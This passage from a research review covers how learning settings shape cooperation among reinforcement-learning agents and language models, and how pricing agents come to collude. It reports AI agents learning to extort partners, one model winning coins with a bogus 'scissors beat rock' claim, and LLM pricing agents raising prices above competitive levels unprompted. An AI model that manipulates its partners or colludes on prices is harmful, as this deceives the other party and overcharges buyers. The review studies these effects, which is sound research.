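The right learning rate therefore depends on how many updates each Q-value receives, so the total length of training can be misleading. An estimate needs 22 updates at α = 0.1, and 229 at α = 0.01, to cover 90% of the distance to a fixed target. If the less-used action in the rarest important situation won't receive that many, a designer can raise α, train for longer or give the agents a simpler view of their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues describe a model with such a simplified view, in which agents see only whether cooperators or defectors are more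 numerous nearby. They warn that too little information can also prevent agents from finding the best strategy.

It is less clear that too much information caused the fall in cooperation beyond three neighbours. Each additional neighbour was also another partner, so an agent's action had less influence on any one neighbour's payoff. This could weaken cooperation even if learning were perfect. Researchers could separate the two effects by letting agents play with 12 neighbours but observe only three.

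### How much depends on the update rule

Ku and colleagues repeated their simulations on scale-free networks, in which a few agents, called hubs, have far more neighbours than the rest. Cooperation peaked among agents with four neighbours, and hubs almost never cooperated. In earlier models, where agents copied successful neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards, hubs sustained cooperation. Whether hubs cooperate can therefore depend on how agents learn. Zheng and colleagues report that populations that mix two update rules often cooperate more than populations that use either rule alone.

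The papers agree more on the preference for a small α and a large γ than on the level of cooperation. Zheng and colleagues also find this preference in simulated games of trust and fairness. But the agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because many of them use similar models and share authors. The review has two authors in common with both Ku and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, and the papers by Geng and colleagues and Li and colleagues have four authors in common.

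All of these agents are simulated and choose between only two actions in games with known payoffs. Zheng and colleagues add that behavioural experiments have not yet sufficiently tested the principles behind such models, and that other learning rules might produce the same patterns.

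## Do the findings hold for neural networks and language models?

Most of the agents so far stored their estimates in tables, which quickly become too large. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) gives the example of a seller that chooses among 15 prices and remembers one round against one rival. Its table needs 3,375 entries, or about 760,000 if it remembers two rounds. Agents with larger problems use a neural network instead. This is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a description of the situation and returns an estimate for each action.

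### What changes without a table

Updating a table changes one entry, but a network uses the same weights for every situation, so one update changes many estimates. A linear model is the simplest example. Suppose its estimate for cooperating is the sum of a base weight, a weight added only if the agent cooperated last round, and another added only if its partner did. If the estimate after mutual cooperation (CC) is 1 too low, an update with a step size of 0.1 raises each weight by 0.1. This raises the estimate by 0.3 for CC, 0.2 for CD and DC, and 0.1 for DD, even though the agent has learned only about CC.

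This sharing speeds up learning when situations are alike, but it can also prevent an agent from representing a strategy. To play win-stay, lose-shift, an agent must rate cooperating above defecting after CC and DD, and below it after CD and DC. In the linear model, the advantages of cooperating after CC and DD always add up to the same total as those after CD and DC, so they can't be positive after both CC and DD and negative after both CD and DC. The model can represent always defect and grim trigger, but not win-stay, lose-shift. A network with a layer of intermediate units, called hidden units, can represent win-stay, lose-shift.

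A neural network also adds settings, including the number of hidden units and the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The term "batch size" becomes ambiguous as well. A deep Q-learner, which uses a network to estimate Q-values, usually stores past experience in a replay buffer and draws a random sample from it for each update. Some papers use "batch" to mean the sample, and others use it to mean the whole buffer.

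Bertrand and colleagues tested whether a deep Q-learner would find win-stay, lose-shift. Their network had 32 hidden units, and they used a discount factor γ of 0.8 and a batch size of 16,384. A network's initial Q-values depend on its random starting weights, so the agent first trained against a random partner. It then played against itself for the rest of the 10,000 updates, while its chance of taking the action with the lower estimated value fell from 50% to 1%.

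The agent began by always defecting. It learned to cooperate after CD, then after DD and then after CC. At around update 6,000 it went back to defecting after CD, which completed the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. In the tabular proof, the agent never cooperates after CD. Shared weights could explain why this agent temporarily did, since an update for one situation can change the action in another, but the experiment did not test this.

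The test shows that a small network can learn the same strategy as a table-based agent. It provides little evidence about the effects of the settings, because all five self-play runs used the same values, and the published list of those values omits the learning rate.

### When patience favours defection

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) varied the learning settings in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* and found that more patience led to more defection. They trained pairs of deep Q-learners in two grid games where cooperating or defecting takes a series of moves. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, and either can temporarily remove the other by hitting it twice with a beam. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are close by. The researchers counted frequent beam use in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack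 as defection.

| Change | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher discount factor γ** | More defection | More defection |
| **Larger replay buffer** | Less defection | Less defection |
| **Larger network** | More defection | Less defection |

In Gathering, firing the beam gives no reward itself. It helps only later, when the agent can collect apples without a rival, so an impatient agent has little reason to attack. An apple collected 25 steps later keeps 78% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 7% at γ = 0.9. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents left each other alone. Leibo and colleagues offer no corresponding explanation for Wolfpack.

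This doesn't contradict the thresholds for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting brings an immediate gain and the punishment comes later. In Gathering, the gain from defecting is delayed. The agents also chose their moves from the current image alone, so they could not retaliate for an attack that had left no visible trace. Patience supports cooperation only if the partner's later behaviour depends on what the agent does now.

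The larger network was better at whichever behaviour was harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

The two buffers held 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, or 100 and 1,000 full games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the other agent helped the agents dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate in Wolfpack. This finding is compatible with Geng and colleagues' result that smaller batches speed up the escape from defection. A smaller batch size, K, adds noise to each update, whereas a smaller replay buffer mainly makes an agent forget sooner.

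### Why policy-gradient learners tend to defect

Many modern agents use policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities of their actions directly. They play some games, work out which actions led to better results than expected, and make those actions more likely. The usual reinforcement learning methods for training language models are also policy-gradient methods.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied such learners in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Suppose the partner reacts only to the agent's last move, and its probability of cooperating is higher by d after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating then lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by an average of 2d in the next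 round. With a discount factor of γ, the agent gains overall only if 2γd > 1. At γ = 0.99, d must be above about 0.505.

Untrained agents hardly respond to each other, so d starts near zero and the first updates push both agents towards defection in every situation. Once they defect nearly all the time, they rarely get rewards that would favour a more responsive strategy. Like a Q-learner, each agent also treats its partner's strategy as fixed, so it ignores any effect of its own behaviour on what the partner learns.

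With T = 2, these payoffs also rule out win-stay, lose-shift, the main way tabular agents learn to cooperate. Neural networks defecting in this game is therefore weak evidence that they behave differently from tabular agents.

Policy-gradient learners can cooperate much more when they choose among strategies instead of single moves. Geng and colleagues gave a population of actor-critic learners a set of strategies, each defined by its chances of cooperating after a partner cooperated and after a partner defected. The reward for a strategy was its long-run payoff against the current population. The learners started with random choices, then moved to always defecting, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat. After that, the population cycled among several strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100%. Long-run payoffs already include the partners' responses,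 which probably made it much easier to learn to cooperate.

### Agents that take their partner's learning into account

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent predicts how its partner's weights will change in the next learning step or steps, and adjusts its own weights to do well after that change. Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat, which two memory-one Q-learners cannot settle on. But a LOLA agent must know its partner's learning rule, and the computation required grows with the square of the number of weights. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, consider LOLA impractical for language models for this reason.

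Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperate only if they look a few learning steps ahead. With many steps, each agent tries to extort the other and both end up with low rewards. An extortionate strategy makes cooperating the partner's best reply but keeps the larger share of the gains for itself. It works against a naive learner, which treats its partner as fixed, but two extortionists do badly together until one gives way. LOLA therefore requires choosing how many steps to look ahead, and a poor choice prevents cooperation.

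In the researchers' own method, an agent watches its partner learn over many games and treats that learning as part of the environment. It remembers all of those games and tries to maximise its total reward over them. One difficulty is that a partner usually averages many games before it updates. If it averages 1,000 games, a single action changes the update by only about a thousandth, but the changed update then affects all of the next 1,000 games. The method adds up these small effects so that they are not lost. When the researchers trained the same network with an earlier rule that gives the current game too much weight, the whole group ended up defecting.

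Cooperation also depended on who was in the group. Learning-aware agents that trained only with naive learners learned to extort them. Groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. In mixed groups, naive learners gave the learning-aware agents an incentive to move from defection to extortion, and other learning-aware agents gave them an incentive to move from extortion to cooperation. The same method raised rewards in a game where two agents must share the work of cleaning a river so that apples can grow.

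### Inferring a partner within a single game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result without separating naive from learning-aware agents. Their agents used a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from round to round, and played games of 100 rounds with the same payoffs. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against random memory-one strategies, drawn afresh from all possible combinations of cooperation probabilities. The agents did not know which kind of partner they faced.

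To do well against so many strategies, an agent has to work out its partner's behaviour during the game and adapt. It does this through in-context learning, which means that its record of the game so far changes what it does next while its weights stay fixed. An agent that adapts so quickly can be extorted by a partner whose weights change slowly between games. Two learners that extort each other in this way gradually become more cooperative.

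The agents learned to cooperate with two training methods, on average over ten runs. They ended up defecting in two control experiments, one in which the researchers removed the random strategies and one in which they told each agent what kind of partner it had. This supports the claim that the need to infer the partner's behaviour matters.

These methods still depend on tuning. For the policy-gradient version, Weis and colleagues searched over the learning rate, the reward scale, the strength of a bonus for random behaviour and other settings, and reported the best combination for each experiment. The chosen learning rates ranged from 0.0005 to 0.005, and γ was always 0.99. When they trained two extortionate policy-gradient agents against each other, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later fell back to defection. A designer must also choose the mix of training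 partners, and the main experiments used only the half-and-half mix.

### Language models trained in social dilemmas

A language model starts with a lot of knowledge about people and cooperation, so it might avoid the trap that untrained networks fall into. Piche and colleagues tested this by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves. They used GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that compares each result with the average of a group of similar games.

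The models played three games. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In the second, two players divided items they valued differently. In the third, called Trust-and-Split, the players exchanged messages before dividing ten coins. In each round, a coin was worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and neither knew at first who valued the coins more.

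Standard training led to greedy play in all three games and all three model families. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's rewards started above the level of mutual defection and then drifted down towards it. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their positions and then each demanded all the coins.

The researchers also tried two cooperative variants. The first rewarded each agent with the sum of both agents' rewards. The second, Advantage Alignment, kept each agent's own reward but changed the update. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

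A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the total is −1 + 3.24 = 2.24, so the update makes cooperating more likely. If it was −2, the total is −4.24, and the update makes cooperating less likely. The agent thus learns to help a partner after things have gone well and to withhold help after they have gone badly.

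The table shows the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen models with 7 billion weights.

| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Standard | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
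| Advantage Alignment | Standard | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Two greedy players split the coins evenly, so each gets 50 in one kind of round and 5 in the other, an average of 27.5. If all the coins go to the player who values them more, each player averages 50. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards came very close to this when they played each other but did badly against a greedy partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the joint gain but were much better protected against greedy partners.

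It was also less reliable than the averages suggest, since two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. Training a different model, Olmo3, with Qwen's settings failed in all three runs, and after about 400 steps its output became malformed. During training, each agent also needs its partner's advantages, which a competitor probably wouldn't share.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), two copies of a smaller model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, also ended in mutual defection when they learned independently, with an average reward of 1 each. The researchers then replaced one copy with a "shaper", which updated its weights only after watching its partner learn over five games of 20 rounds. The shaper earned 3.96 per round, close to the maximum of 4, and its partner earned 0.10. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual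 cooperation was best for it, the pair learned to cooperate and the partner earned 2.86. An agent that can influence how its partner learns can therefore exploit that partner or cooperate with it, depending on the agent's rewards.

The independent learners may have defected partly because their training was short. If each of the 200 to 300 training epochs covered one full set of games, the learners played 100,000 to 150,000 rounds. Even the faster of Barfuss and Meylahn's tabular learners took about that many rounds to learn to cooperate.

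### What stands in for γ, ε and α?

None of the three settings carries over directly to a language model, but each has rough counterparts.

| Tabular setting | Rough counterpart | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Discount factor γ** | Discount on later rounds, game length, and whether later rewards count towards earlier replies | Fixed and random game lengths gave similar results |
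| **Exploration rate ε** | Sampling temperature and any bonus for random behaviour | The main experiments did not vary them |
| **Learning rate α** | Step size, number of updates, and limits on each update | One model's settings failed on another |
| **Starting Q-values** | The original model's habits and the names of the actions | A shaper exploited partners with very different starting habits |
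| **Batch size K** | Number of games behind each update | Less noise helped in one game |

Patience depends first on whether training connects one round with the next. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that language-model training usually treats each reply as a separate episode with an immediate reward. This amounts to a discount factor of γ = 0 between rounds, at which no memory-one strategy can sustain cooperation. The experiments described here avoided this by crediting each move with rewards from later rounds.

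Game length is another limit. If γ is the chance that a game continues after each round, as in the experiments with people, 20 rounds correspond roughly to γ = 0.95 and 100 rounds to γ = 0.99. In theory, a known last round should make cooperation harder because players can't punish a defection in that round, but Piche and colleagues found no difference between fixed and random lengths.

A language model explores because it chooses its words at random. It assigns a probability to each next word or word fragment, using the same softmax rule and temperature as the agents described earlier, and draws one according to those probabilities. If a model defects 99% of the time at a temperature of 1, it cooperates about 9% of the time at a temperature of 2 and 0.01% of the time at 0.5. Two such models would cooperate by chance in the same round once in 10,000 rounds at a temperature of 1, and once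 in 120 at a temperature of 2. When a model reasons at length before it acts, the temperature affects every step of the reasoning, so its effect on the final move is harder to predict.

The learning rate is the hardest setting to translate to neural networks. In a network, it applies to the weights instead of the estimates, and its effect on behaviour depends on the optimiser and the model. Designers also limit how far training can change a model, often by penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour. Such a penalty could preserve a cooperative habit or slow the learning of a new one.

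The starting point has been tested most directly. Garcia Segura and colleagues used different names for the actions to obtain partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper exploited all of them, earning at least 3.95 per round. This result does not show whether the starting point matters when two ordinary learners play each other, the case that the tabular work on basins of attraction describes.

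Piche and colleagues removed much of the noise due to luck by comparing each result only with those of games that had the same random events. Without this step, the average reward of Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split fell from 41 to 27. Noise can free tabular agents from defection, but here reducing it helped. The two results concern different learning rules, so neither refutes the other.

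The language-model experiments confirm one tabular finding, that independent learners often end in defection even when cooperation would give both a higher reward. They have not tested how high γ must be for cooperation to start, how much exploration is possible before it breaks down, or whether slower learning helps. There is therefore no evidence that values used in the tabular studies, such as γ = 0.99 or ε = 0.1, have the same effect in language-model experiments.

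### Models whose weights no longer change

Many language models in use have fixed weights, so they have no learning rate during play, and γ affects their moves only through habits acquired in training. They can still respond to a partner because the text they read before each move includes the earlier rounds. In game-theoretic terms, such a model has a fixed strategy with a long memory, though its partner may be learning.

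Fixed strategies can be easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, which they ran with little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began taking a growing share of the rewards in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes claimed that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. When the partner was instead a frozen agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the small model learned that cooperating earned it the most reward.

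Instructions alone were less effective than training. Models prompted to reciprocate behaved much like tit-for-tat players in the prisoner's dilemma, but they did not achieve robust cooperation in the two more complex games.

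## When do the same settings lead to price collusion?

Two sellers that compete on price face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each can gain by undercutting the other, but if both do it, both earn less. Here too, patient agents that remember the last round can learn to cooperate, but they do it by keeping prices high, so their customers pay more.

### Price competition as a dilemma

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the market that many later experiments copy. Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make, and buyers can choose either product or neither. The share of potential buyers who choose seller 1 is

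x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x = exp[(2 − price) / 0.25]

A seller's profit is this share multiplied by its price minus 1. If each seller charges the price that is best for it given the other's price, both charge 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92. With only these two prices to choose from, the sellers would earn the following profits (the row seller's comes first):

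| | Other charges 1.92 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

Charging 1.92 is the cooperative action. If both sellers do this, buyers pay 31% more than at the competitive price, and the share of potential buyers who buy anything falls from 94% to 73%.

With more prices available, the best reply to a price of 1.92 is 1.66, which earns 0.41. If the rival punished this by charging 1.47 forever, the monopoly price would be stable at discount factors γ above about 0.4.

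Researchers usually report the outcome as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 at competitive prices and 1 at monopoly prices, but it does not rise in proportion to the price. At a price of 1.70, halfway between the two, it is already 0.71, because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

### How Q-learners came to charge high prices

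Calvano and colleagues let each agent choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The agents remembered both prices from the previous round, so each had a table of 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor γ was 0.95. The agents began by pricing at random, and their exploration rate then fell as ε = exp(−βt), where t is the number of rounds so far and β sets the speed of the decay. At β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, ε halves about every 173,000 rounds.

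The economists combined 100 learning rates α, from 0.025 to 0.25, with 100 values of β up to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. A session ended when neither agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. Sessions lasted about 850,000 rounds on average in the middle of the grid, and from 400,000 to several million elsewhere.

Across the grid, the average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90. It tended to be highest when the agents learned slowly and explored a lot, although reducing α or β too far lowered it. No one instructed the agents to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

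For further tests, the economists fixed α at 0.15 and β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, so that random moves alone would update each Q-value about 20 times.

| Change to the market or the agents | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| γ = 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
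| Random changes in demand | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

The gain fell smoothly as γ fell, starting well before γ reached the theoretical threshold of about 0.4. Learners in the prisoner's dilemma also needed more patience than theory requires. A gain of 0.16 is close to competition, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available price would already produce a gain of about 0.12.

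When γ fell below 0.35, the gain rose slightly again, which theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the speed of learning is the cause, as with the fall in cooperation at very high γ. Once an agent's values have settled, a new reward has a weight of α(1 − γ), which is 13 times as large at γ = 0.35 as at γ = 0.95. The impatient agents may therefore have learned too fast for an environment where their rival was still exploring.

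Part of the effect of adding sellers also comes from learning. A third seller enlarged the table to about 50,000 entries and a fourth to more than 750,000, but exploration faded on the same schedule. When exploration faded more slowly and the learning rate was lower, three sellers reached a gain of about 0.75.

Starting values had a smaller effect than in the self-play proof by Bertrand and colleagues, but in the same direction. When all Q-values started at the same large number and the agents never explored at random, they learned to collude almost perfectly. Each price they tried earned less than its Q-value predicted, which led them to test the alternatives systematically.

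### What happens after a price cut?

You can't tell from high prices alone why sellers keep them high. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues waited until the agents' strategies had settled, forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, and then let both agents follow their learned strategies.

Suppose both sellers have settled on 1.78, the most common price among sessions that ended with equal prices, and the test forces one of them down to 1.58. Its profit rises from 0.32 to 0.35 in that round. In the next round, both sellers charge about 1.55 and earn 0.25 each, so the cheating seller loses more than twice what it gained. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable, and cuts from 1.78 reduced the cheating seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average.

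This pattern resembles win-stay, lose-shift, but the agents punish less harshly and return more slowly. Grim trigger never appeared, as expected among agents that explore.

When the forced cut was small, both agents charged less than the cut price in the next round. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices would not overshoot like this if they were merely drifting back to a resting point. But a price drop after a disturbance is not always a punishment for undercutting. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) cites a study by Epivent and Lambin in which the agents also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, even when they had learned to charge less than the competitive price.

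### Collusion or poor learning?

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts that in 2023 Calvano and colleagues called collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if undercutting would be profitable but the agents have failed to learn this. Buyers pay the same in both cases, but a better learner would end spurious collusion and might strengthen genuine collusion. Each explanation for the high prices involves a different learning setting.

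| Explanation | Setting | What should lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers punish price cuts | Discount factor and memory | Impatience, or no memory of past prices |
| Agents explore too little | Exploration rate | More exploration |
| Agents update only the price they charged | Update rule | Updating the values of all prices |

The first explanation fits the main experiment well. Either lowering γ or removing the agents' memory nearly eliminated the profit gain. Across the grid, the harshness of the punishment correlated with the profit gain at 0.76. At α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, both agents played best replies to each other in about half of the sessions. On average, the agents could have gained only 0.2% by switching to a best reply.

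*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) tests the effect of patience more specifically. Demand was randomly high or low in each round, and the agents saw which it was before setting their prices. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high. Economic theory predicts that moderately patient sellers will remove the temptation by charging less in those rounds, and Ye's agents did so at a medium γ. At a high γ, they mostly charged the same price in both kinds of round, and price cuts were rarely profitable. Agents that had merely failed to learn seem unlikely to lower their prices specifically when undercutting was most tempting.

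Abada and Lambin blame imperfect exploration instead. In support of this view, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners with a large enough exploration rate do not collude. But both explanations predict this result, because constant exploration also destroys genuine cooperation once ε passes a limit, as it does for win-stay, lose-shift. The grid in the main experiment is more informative because exploration always faded to zero there. Within the grid's range, more exploration improved collusion. Pairs that had explored more were more likely to end up playing best replies, and their profit gains tended to be higher.

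Asker, Fershtman and Pakes attribute high prices to how agents update their estimates. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.80 and each earn 0.33. Either one could have earned 0.36 by charging 1.61 instead, but an ordinary Q-learner finds this out only if it happens to try that price. An agent that knows how demand works can calculate what every price would have earned and update all its estimates at once. Frick reports that in Asker and colleagues' experiments, agents that did this typically ended up at competitive prices, while agents that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged kept prices high.

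These agents had no memory, according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), so they could not have punished anyone. Their high prices were spurious, much like the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described. The experiment shows how such prices arise, but it does not explain away the punishments that agents with memory learn. Which kind of high price a study finds depends largely on whether its agents can remember a rival's price.

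### Is learning too slow to matter?

A round must last long enough for buyers to respond to the new prices, or the agents won't observe useful profits. At one round an hour, 850,000 rounds take 97 years. At one every five minutes, they still take eight years.

Calvano and colleagues expected more advanced algorithms to be faster, and Frick tested this in the same market. Frick's agents used soft actor-critic, which relies on neural networks, so what they learned about one price also changed their estimates for nearby prices. The method keeps some randomness in an agent's choices but lets it explore less when the best price is clear. The agents could charge any price in a range and maximised average profit instead of discounted profit.

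| Agents | Rounds | At one round an hour | At one round every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners, middle of the grid | 850,000 | 97 years | 8 years |
| Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 6 years | 6 months |

After 50,000 rounds, Frick forced each agent in turn to undercut its rival for one round. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests, and in those cases the rival cut its price and then gradually raised it again. Most of the profitable cuts earned the cheating agent a few hundredths of a percent or less.

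This is much faster, but the collusion was weaker. The average profit gain was about 0.30, equivalent to a price only about 6% above the competitive one. Two sellers that priced at random would have reached 0.40, because most of the available prices are above the competitive price. Passing the test is also weak evidence of collusion when prices are low. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level, 41% of the cuts were already unprofitable, as expected if there was little to gain by undercutting. The most convincing cases are therefore the runs that combined high prices with effective punishment.

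Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another method based on neural networks. It reached high prices fastest, with a profit gain above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months at one round an hour. But the collusion was spurious, because these agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, and a rival could have undercut them without retaliation.

Firms could avoid the wait by training their agents in a simulation. Most studies treat exploration as free, and *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls it a "costless pre-game". Grondin and colleagues object that a real firm exploring so freely would lose so much money that it might go bankrupt or replace its managers. The loss depends on which prices the agent may try. In the standard market, sellers earn more when both set prices at random than when they compete, so the results barely show the cost of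 exploration.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) included markets in which most of the available prices earned less than the competitive price. Exploring with random prices was therefore costly, but the agents still learned to collude, with profit gains of about 0.70 to 0.75. This cost gives firms a strong reason to train agents elsewhere first.

### Rivals that did not train together

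An agent trained in a simulation will meet a rival it did not train with. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained many pairs of Q-learners separately, then had agents from different pairs compete with their strategies fixed. The average profit gain fell from 0.70–0.87 to about zero and stayed there however long they played.

Each agent had learned a strategy that fitted one rival. Two pairs could settle on the same price and still differ in how they punished price cuts and returned to high prices. When agents from different pairs met, neither responded to the signals that the other's old partner had used.

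If the agents keep learning, collusion can return. Calvano and colleagues rematched their agents with exploration turned off but learning still on. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to slightly below its original level in less than a tenth of the time the first round of learning had taken. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw collusion return, but they considered the process too slow for a real market. The two findings are compatible because their agents had needed more than two million rounds on average, and a tenth of that would still take 23 years at one round an hour.

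Eschenbaum and colleagues let each agent see only its own last price, which prevented it from fitting its strategy to one rival's habits. In some of the markets, mainly those with higher costs, the agents learned high prices and kept them against unfamiliar rivals. But an agent with a fixed strategy that never sees its rival's price can't punish a price cut, so this collusion is spurious by the definition above. The researchers conclude that the greater danger may be firms coordinating on how they design their algorithms, which raises the separate question of whether each firm would choose such a design for itself.

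### What the agents see, and when they act

In most of these experiments, both sellers change their prices at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues varied this, so that whenever one seller changed its price, the other did too with probability q. At q = 1 the sellers always act together, and at q = 0 they act independently. The agents with memory used α = 0.1, β = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 0.95, and each made about a million updates.

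| What the agents see | Result when they act independently |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Prices close to competitive |
| The rival's average price since their own last change | Little collusion and hardly any punishment |
| The rival's current price | High profit gain and consistent punishment |

Agents that see nothing can only collude by coupling, which requires both to return to the high price at the same time. If only one returns, its rival's price is still low, so the attempt fails. Agents that see their rival's current price can respond to a cut on their next turn. An average hides the timing and size of a cut, which probably makes it harder for agents to learn to punish one. Conjeaud and colleagues ran only ten sessions for each value of q with memory, but the results differed greatly between the two kinds of information.

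More information about customers can reduce collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024) gave Q-learners labels that sorted buyers into groups, and the agents set a separate price for each group. The agents tended to divide the market, with each charging a high price to some groups while both competed hard for the rest. Finer labels reduced collusion overall. About three-quarters of this reduction came from the larger number of groups and the rest from better knowledge of what each buyer would pay.

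### Sellers that use language models

A firm can skip the long training period by using an existing language model to set its prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of language-model agents in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-term profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or price wars, or of the rival being a program. The agents quickly and consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, the result also holds for GPT-5.2 and for agents instructed to discount the future.

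Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects. With a version that repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the agents earned almost as much as a monopolist would. With another version that mentioned that lower prices can increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset some sessions to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The agents also responded to a rival's low price by charging low prices themselves, and this response faded over several rounds. It resembles the punishments that Q-learners develop, but the language models did not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it.

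Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested patience by stating a discount factor, γ, in the instructions. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. When both sellers had γ = 0.95, they settled on an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. This took about 195 rounds, or eight days at one round an hour. When both had γ = 0, they charged the competitive price of 1.47.

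A number in a language model's instructions can therefore have much the same effect as γ in a Q-learner's update rule, though the model may just be following those instructions.

Differences between the sellers weakened collusion in most cases. In theory, one impatient seller should be enough to end collusion, but a patient and an impatient seller still charged 1.62 on average, a profit gain of about 0.5 instead of 0.9. In one run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The impatient seller's best reply was about 1.55, which would have raised its profit by roughly 1%, so its price stayed up because it optimised imperfectly. When only one of two patient sellers could see its rival's past prices, the average price was 1.58. Pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevented stable collusion, whereas pairing a large model with a smaller one left prices at 1.78,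 with the smaller model following the larger one's lead.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion fails with five sellers, with a price increase of only 3%. But they measured every increase against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and in their demand formula the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns below instead use the competitive price for each number of sellers.

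| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached exactly the price a monopolist would charge for three products. Five sellers never settled on a common price, and the figure given for them is the lowest price any of them charged in the last round. Even that price was well above the competitive level, so adding sellers protects buyers less than the original comparison suggests.

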